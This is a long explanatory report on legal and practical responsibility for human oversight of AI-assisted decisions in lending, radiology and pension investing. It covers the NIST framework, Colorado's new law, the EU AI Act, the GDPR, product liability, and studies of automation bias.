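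An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST uses the new term in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a May meeting with more than 400 participants. Almost four years after the framework appeared, NIST still lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" among its future work.

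### How voluntary guidance gains legal weight

Ignoring the NIST framework breaks no law, but a court may consider the framework, like other published guidance, in a negligence case. A claimant might argue that the defendant never followed advice on operator proficiency that NIST had published years earlier. A defendant might present its records as proof of care. Neither argument is conclusive, and the defendant's is weak if it shows only that the company followed the framework, since the framework lets organisations choose which outcomes to pursue.

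Regulators can have a similar effect. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that another voluntary NIST document, the draft Cyber AI Profile, could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This forecast is about cybersecurity, and it may be wrong about the profile or the risk framework. But official expectations can bind in practice before any law requires them to be met. A bank, for example, has good reason to take notice when the OCC (2026), a federal banking regulator, gives its examiners a framework that includes human-in-the-loop controls.

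A legislature can also write a framework into a statute. Colorado's 2024 AI Act included an affirmative defence for companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and had discovered and corrected the violation. The defence would have given companies a strong reason to adopt one or the other, but no court applied it because the act never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

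### Colorado's replacement law

The new law drops much of what made risk frameworks useful to companies under the old one. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the procedural obligations it removes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mentions neither NIST nor ISO. Under the bill, compliance is no defence to a claim under any other law, and using automated technology does not excuse a breach.

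The law applies when technology that processes personal data "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance or health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants. If a loan officer refuses an applicant largely because of a low score, the law applies even though the officer made the final decision.

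Developers must tell deployers the system's intended uses, its known limitations and, where applicable, how to carry out human review. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The affected person can then ask for incorrect data to be corrected and for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

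The definition of that review is stricter than anything in the NIST outcomes. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output". This last condition will be hard to prove or disprove from records, because a reviewer who agrees with the system in 98% of cases may be deferring to it, or the system may usually be right. The right to review also arises only after an adverse outcome, so the law does not require a careful person to take part in the first decision.

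For claims of unlawful discrimination, the law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. The law generally voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for its own discriminatory acts onto the other. It does not assign a separate share to the loan officer, so any blame or discipline the officer faces will come from the employer or from other law.

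Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules. As of 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to start on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

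This law would help little in either constructed case. Its main duties do not apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees or, except in employment decisions, to a Colorado hospital covered by federal health-privacy law. The trustee's decision concerned the fund's bonds and was not a decision about an individual based on personal data. A voluntary framework could therefore apply to the pension fund where this statute does not.

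### The trustee's decision under the framework

If the pension fund had adopted the NIST framework before licensing the investment-advice system, it would have started with Map, asking how much loss it could tolerate and what it would cost if the system were wrong. Under Map 2.2, it would also have documented the system's "knowledge limits" and how people may use and oversee its output. It might then have learned that the developer had never tested the system on a period with many corporate defaults. Under Govern 6.1, the fund would also have addressed the risks of depending on an outside supplier, including what it would do if the supplier refused to disclose such tests.

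The board would then have to define the trustee's role. Under Govern 3.2, it should be clear whether the trustee forms a view first and uses the system as a second opinion, or sees the recommendation first and looks for reasons to reject it. The constructed case resembles the second arrangement, though nobody seems to have chosen it. Govern 2.3 would make the fund's leadership responsible for decisions about the risk of using the system. In a small fund, however, the trustee who approves the trades may be part of that leadership, so one person could accept the risk, oversee the system and act on its advice. The fund could then meet Govern 2.3 on paper without having an independent check.

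Under Map 3.4, the fund would ask whether the trustee knew enough about the system to tell when its advice was unreliable. Map 3.4 sets no pass mark, so the fund would have to decide whether a half-day course is enough or whether the trustee should first work through past recommendations that turned out badly. Under Map 3.5, the fund would write down how the trustee reviews a recommendation, but it would still have to decide how long a review should take, when to consult a human adviser, and how large a trade must be before the whole board votes on it. NIST's account of transparency includes how and when end users made their decisions, so the fund has some reason to keep the trustee's notes as well as the system's explanation.

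Manage 2.4 becomes important after the first default. It calls for the organisation to have assigned responsibility for overriding or switching off a system whose results are "inconsistent with intended use". The fund would need to have named the person responsible and decided what would trigger an override or shutdown. Otherwise the trustee might keep approving recommendations while the board waited for the trustee to object.

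The loss does not prove that the system or the trustee failed. Corporate bonds usually pay more than government bonds because the borrowers may default, so a sensible purchase can lose money. The framework calls for monitoring a system's performance but has no test for separating bad advice from bad luck. To help tell them apart, the fund could record the system's assumed default rate before each purchase and compare it with the actual rate across many purchases. A single year with several defaults would probably be too little evidence to show that the advice was bad.

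## Provider, deployer and user in European law

The EU's AI Act is binding, whereas a company can choose which parts of the NIST framework to follow. Dhiman notes that a party's duties under the Act depend on its role and on the sale and use of particular systems, regardless of how good its management system is. Most of the duties concerning human decisions cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

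A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under EU product law. Most diagnostic software falls into this group, so the scan-checking tool would probably qualify as a medical device. A system can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes recruitment and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so it would cover a credit-scoring system. The pension fund's investment system probably falls outside both groups because it assesses bonds, not people. If so, the Act does not require its developer to design it for human oversight or the fund to arrange any, however much money depends on its advice.

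Providers classify their own systems, and national authorities supervise them. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if it promotes those uses in its marketing.

### What the provider must build

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that let the deployer interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. In the missed-bleed case, the developer would have to disclose in them that the tool detects small bleeds poorly.

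Article 14 concerns the design of the system, which people must be able to oversee effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

1. understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
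2. remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system informs or recommends decisions that people make;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in the system's operation or bring it safely to a halt.

The provider can supply only part of what these abilities require. It can put an override button on the radiologist's screen, but the hospital decides how many scans the radiologist has to read in an hour. The second ability is also modest, because someone can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They question whether the law should require only awareness of the risk, and propose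 that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to research on how people work with AI. Whether overseers have the five abilities is an empirical question, but the Act largely assumes that good design and training can provide them.

Article 14 specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although legislators can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. One overseer may be enough for a credit score or a diagnosis.

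### What the deployer must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's main duties, including a requirement to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". ISO/IEC 42001 recommends something similar, but only in its guidance. "Support" may be the most important word. A well-trained radiologist with two minutes for each scan arguably lacks it, but the article does not mention time or workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

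A deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. If the hospital's records had shown that the tool was missing a dangerous number of bleeds, this duty could have required the hospital to switch it off before the patient arrived. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

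Deployers that use Annex III systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are doing so. For example, a bank must tell loan applicants that it uses a scoring system. The patient in the missed-bleed case probably has no such right under Article 26, because the scan-checking tool is high-risk as a medical device, not under Annex III. The patient would have this right if the tool also counted as an emergency triage system, which Annex III lists.

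Article 27 requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must state in the assessment how often it will use the system, whom the system could harm, how human oversight will work, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

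A bank that planned to have one loan officer review hundreds of scores a day would therefore have to describe that arrangement to a regulator. The hospital would probably not have to describe its radiologists' workload, because the scan-checking tool is not an Annex III system.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's much heavier duties, sometimes without intending to. The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out three ways this can happen:

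- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the obligations differently in this case.
- The deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- The deployer changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third way matters most for organisations that use general-purpose chatbots. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of a company that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. A radiology department that configured a chatbot to look for bleeds could be in a similar position. The hospital would then have to take on the provider's duties, including managing risk, preparing technical documentation and assessing whether the system complies with the Act.

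The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also made failure to cooperate punishable by the same fines as other breaches of operators' duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

However, an original provider does not owe any of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore say this in its terms and leave the hospital to test the system with little information about how it works. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

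### The employee

A loan officer uses the bank's scoring system under the bank's authority, so the bank is the deployer. Article 26 requires the bank to choose suitable overseers but imposes no duties on them. If the officer ignores every warning, the Act gives the authorities no obvious case against the officer, though they can act against the bank if it failed in its own duties. A doctor in solo practice, by contrast, is both deployer and overseer.

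The officer still has obligations from other sources. Article 26 does not affect other duties under EU and national law, and an employment contract normally requires staff to follow their employer's procedures. The officer's role responsibility as overseer therefore depends largely on what the employer has written down.

According to a European Commission FAQ, the Act does not require any particular internal governance, but providers of high-risk systems must have an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Article 26 has no equivalent for deployers. The developer of the scan-checking tool would have to document who is responsible for what internally, while the hospital, where somebody makes the diagnosis, would only have to assign suitable people.

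### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the dates as follows:

| Duties under the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
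| High-risk systems under product law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so once a developer has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones. If the scan-checking tool is on sale by July 2028 and its design never changes significantly, a private hospital might never have to comply with Article 26 for it. Developers update AI systems frequently, so much will depend on what counts as a significant change.

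The Omnibus could also reduce the requirements for medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit how far the corresponding parts of the Act apply. Those parts can include the developer's duty to design for human oversight (Article 14), but not the hospital's duty to assign competent overseers (Article 26).

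**AI literacy.** Article 4 applies to all AI systems, including the pension fund's. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on organisations, particularly smaller ones. The fund should still offer its trustees some training, but it would not breach Article 4 just because one of them learned little from it. Article 26 still sets a stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

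**Harmonised standards.** Delays in writing technical standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards and guidance, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore start even if some standards are still missing.

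The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the standard's listing in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October 2026. Following the standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. The European standards bodies have also been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which would be more relevant to the people making decisions.

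The public may find it hard to follow the development of EU standards for AI. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request on 27 November for the Commission to address the openness of the process. If the standards define what effective oversight means in practice, patients and borrowers have an interest in who writes them.

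### When a decision counts as human

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, restricts significant decisions made about a person by solely automated means, that is, without real human involvement. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

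A company could easily avoid these obligations if any human signature were enough. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities therefore ask for meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the computer's result without any actual influence on it does not count.

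Under the SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen*, companies cannot avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between a scoring agency and a lender that "draws strongly" on the score. The Court gave no numerical test for when reliance becomes strong. Strong reliance was easier to establish in OQ's case, where banks almost always followed a low score, than it will be for a bank that sometimes disagrees with the score.

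The AI Act has no "human-in-the-loop exemption", as Data Protection Report puts it. A recruitment system that only supports a human recruiter can still be high-risk, so adding a person to the process does not remove the provider's or deployer's duties.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in human decisions without replacing human assessment, or perform a preparatory task. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it.

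Almost any score could be described as preparation for a human decision, but the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants the preparatory exemption read narrowly. If several components together materially influence a decision about an individual, a provider cannot exempt them by calling each one preparatory. An Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their finances or behaviour. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a commentator who singles out credit decisions as an area where this matters. Software that only sorts loan applications by date might qualify for the exemption, but software that produces credit scores would not.

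### Three hundred scores a day

A loan officer who signs off on 300 scored applications in an eight-hour day without a break has 96 seconds for each. In that time, the officer would struggle to read a file, compare it with the score and form an independent view, though a brief review might be enough for a simple application. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a minimum time for a review.

If the score comes from an outside agency and the bank nearly always follows it, the SCHUFA judgment probably makes the score an automated decision, even if an officer signs the final decision. If the bank calculates its own score, a court would have to ask whether the officer has any real influence. Useful evidence would include how often the officer departs from the score, what other information appears on the screen, and whether the bank penalises staff for slow work or for overriding the system. DLA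 Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, which would give the bank some of this evidence.

The answer could also differ between applicants on the same day. The officer might spend 12 minutes on each of 20 difficult applications and divide the other four hours among the remaining 280, at about 51 seconds each. The 20 decisions would look human and the rest automated in substance, even though the same trained person approved them all with the same authority. A policy document that describes "human review of every application" would not show this difference.

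The bank may do better to admit that the routine decisions are automated. Article 22 would allow this if, for example, the decisions were necessary for the loan contract, and applicants would then have a right to human intervention. If the bank refused 60 of the 300 applications, the officer could spend eight minutes on each refusal instead of 96 seconds on each application. This would probably help applicants more than a signature on every file, although the officer would no longer catch loans that the system wrongly approved.

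The scoring system is high-risk under the AI Act in either arrangement. From December 2027, the bank must give the person overseeing the system the necessary support, unless the system is exempt as an older one. An authority could reasonably ask how 96 seconds per application meets that requirement.

### Who pays for harm

The AI Act provides for fines but gives an injured person no right to compensation, so any such right must come from other law. The most important change to that law is the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product.

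The new directive settles that argument by counting software, and therefore AI systems, as products. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A scan-checking tool that misses one bleed is not necessarily defective, since no diagnostic method catches everything, but the patient's case would be stronger if the tool missed far more small bleeds than its instructions suggested.

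If the tool was defective, the radiologist's mistake would not protect the developer from the patient's claim. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The developer might later recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but it still has a reason to care about how customers use its products.

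The directive offers much less to people who suffer only financial harm. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. It does not cover a refused loan or the pension fund's loss on its bonds. An applicant like OQ could seek compensation under the GDPR if a breach of that law caused damage. The pension fund would have to rely on its contract with the software company.

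Claims against the hospital, the bank or their staff mostly depend on national law. A deployer is liable as a manufacturer under the directive only in limited situations, such as when it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Otherwise the patient would normally have to prove that the hospital or radiologist was at fault, and national rules determine when the employer pays for its employee's negligence.

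In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such fault-based claims easier. It would have allowed courts to order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants who sue a deployer must therefore rely on national rules of evidence, which differ considerably across the EU.

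### The duty to explain and access to the evidence

Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong* (2026) that even where the law is clear about which organisation must explain a decision, that organisation often lacks the technical evidence to do so. An AI-assisted decision can depend on a model from one company, software from another, and data and business rules from several more. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

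The AI Act only partly addresses this problem. Article 25 requires component suppliers to help the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider to help a new one. An ordinary deployer gets no comparable right to technical documentation or testing access. It receives the instructions for use and must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A bank whose supplier holds the logs on its own servers may therefore have no logs to keep.

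Yet the applicant's questions go to the bank. Under Article 86 of the Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank could probably explain that a low score led to the refusal, but it might not know why the score was low.

Courts have begun to reduce this problem under the GDPR. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling helps a person dealing with the company that made the automated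 decision, but it gives a bank no general right to inspect its supplier's model.

The revised Product Liability Directive also helps the injured person more than the deployer. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, so the patient could obtain test results from the developer that the hospital never saw when it bought the tool. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

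A deployer can best protect itself by negotiating for evidence before it signs the contract. The bank could require its supplier to record the model version and threshold for each score and to notify it of updates. A large bank can probably insist on this, but a small hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

Better records from suppliers would still not show what the human did. Remote biometric identification systems are the only ones whose logs must, under the Act, identify the people who verified a result. To show that the loan officer looked at anything besides the score, the bank would have to keep its own record of what the officer opened, how long the review took and why the officer agreed.

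## Human oversight and how well people correct AI

The AI Act, the GDPR and Colorado's new law all rely on a person who can disagree with an AI system. Researchers have run many experiments, a large share of them with doctors, to test whether people disagree in the right cases. The results depend heavily on the task and on what the person has to work with.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm from the AI system less likely or less severe. By that standard, a loan officer who signs every file, including the mistaken refusals, provides no effective oversight, even if the bank's policy calls the job oversight.

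### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that overseers are effective only if they can change the outcome, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Monotonous work can weaken their control of their own actions. For example, someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars in which nothing ever happens will eventually stop paying attention.

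In terms of what an organisation can provide or check, an overseer needs:

1. evidence that does not come from the AI system, such as the images against which a radiologist can check the tool's mark;
2. competence, both in the task and in the kinds of error the system makes;
3. enough time to look at the evidence and form a view;
4. authority to override the output;
5. an incentive to use that authority when the output looks wrong.

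A loan officer who sees only a credit score cannot meet the first condition, no matter how good the training, because the officer has nothing to compare the score with.

The incentive is the hardest condition to verify from a policy document. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may accept a wrong output if they doubt they can explain their decision to override it. They also describe a role conflict in hiring, where a manager has to correct unfairness in the AI's ranking while also being responsible for recruiting the best candidates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". A bank that pays its officers by the number of files they close would not meet that requirement.

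Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight are essentially the usual conditions for moral responsibility, except that they add the wish to reduce the risk. An overseer who lacks time or evidence is therefore ineffective and, to that extent, not to blame. The organisation may still blame them, using them as what critics call a moral crumple zone.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

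An organisation can have someone approve each case before the decision takes effect, monitor many cases for patterns, or review cases afterwards. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, similar to the one in the missed-bleed case. The radiologist who reads a scan with the tool is mainly a user. The overseers are a senior radiologist, who audits diagnoses, and safety officers, who watch for a decline in the tool's performance. But they also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as an overseer, so one person can be a user and an overseer at the same time.

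Approval is the only one of these arrangements that can reliably protect the patient being treated, but the person approving sees one case at a time, so a high error rate can go unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

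Reviewing a decision after it takes effect is too late for the person affected, but by then the reviewer may know how the case turned out. But in lending, a bank eventually learns only which approved borrowers defaulted, never whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch the errors of AI systems that take many steps by themselves, and that people need to supervise these systems while they run. The person monitoring then needs an alarm that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching human involvement to the stakes, with closer involvement above a certain value or where the affected people are vulnerable. The pension fund could apply this by monitoring small trades and having the trustee study the large ones.

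### When overriding reduces errors

Suppose that an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The overseer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the outputs that were right. For each case, review removes *e·c* errors on average and adds *(1−e)·f*. It reduces the total only if

*e·c > (1−e)·f*

In a constructed example of 1,000 cases, *e* = 5%, *c* = 40% and *f* = 2%. The AI makes 50 errors, and the overseer corrects 20 of them. The overseer also overrides 2% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 19 new errors. That leaves 49 errors instead of 50, even though a person signed all 1,000 files. At the loan officer's pace of 96 seconds per file, this net reduction of one error takes almost 27 hours of review.

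Reviewing a yes-or-no decision helps only if an override is more likely to be right than wrong. In this example, 20 of the 39 overrides were right.

| AI error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 50 | 49 |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 50 | 39.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 4% | 50 | 68 |
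| 5% | 80% | 2% | 50 | 29 |
| 20% | 40% | 2% | 200 | 136 |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 10 | 25.8 |

Small changes in *f* matter a great deal because most outputs are correct, so the overseer has many more chances to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. The overseers in the first and last rows are equally skilled, but the one in the last row more than doubles the number of errors because the AI makes so few.

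The formula treats all errors as equally bad. That is roughly reasonable in hiring, where an override gives the job to one applicant instead of another, but not in emergency scans. If the radiologist wrongly doubts a correct "normal" mark, the patient may get a second scan and spend a few more hours in hospital, while a missed bleed can cause brain damage. To account for this difference, one can multiply each side of the formula by the harm caused by that type of error. With these weights, finding 20 bleeds would far outweigh 19 false alarms.

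Few organisations know their *c* and *f*. A hospital can estimate *c* from test scans with known bleeds, and *f* by having a specialist re-examine cases in which a radiologist overruled the tool. Both estimates require an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that hiring may lack one, as the provider and the deployer can hold different views of fairness. They conclude that, for now, only expert testimony can establish that automation bias influenced an overseer.

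### Following wrong advice

A small study of British breast screening suggests that an organisation would overestimate *c* if it assumed that staff find problems as well with AI as without it. Sánchez reports that ten readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic. But the readers' situation was close to that of the radiologist in the missed-bleed case, who looked through the images after the tool had marked them as normal.

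Wrong suggestions can do even more damage than missing ones. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. This is good evidence that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. The results are weak evidence of how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because no patient's health depended on the answers and a real product with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long.

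*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports how researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors would make the same mistake with a chatbot they were free to ignore. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

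Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). It was probably larger on the flawed cases alone, since the other half had sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice left the doctors worse off than no advice.

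Some of this may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Rejecting good advice

People also override outputs that they should have accepted, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found both problems in one experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed addition and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The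 professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

One group decided without AI. Another had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and a third had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not measurably change how often the professionals followed the AI's advice. Without AI advice, they had favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained.

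Yet they did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, and they earned no more than colleagues without AI. The generic AI therefore changed whom they discriminated against, but the fair AI did not influence them enough to remove their own preferences. The stakes were only a few euros, and recruiters normally know more than six characteristics of an applicant, but the participants make such decisions for a living.

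In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Article 14 nevertheless relies on oversight to help protect fundamental rights.

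### Losing the skill to disagree

An overseer's ability to catch errors could also decline with years of AI use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 paper that Sánchez appraises, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI.

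The study's conclusion, according to HMP Global Learning Network, was only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unassisted detection. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause.

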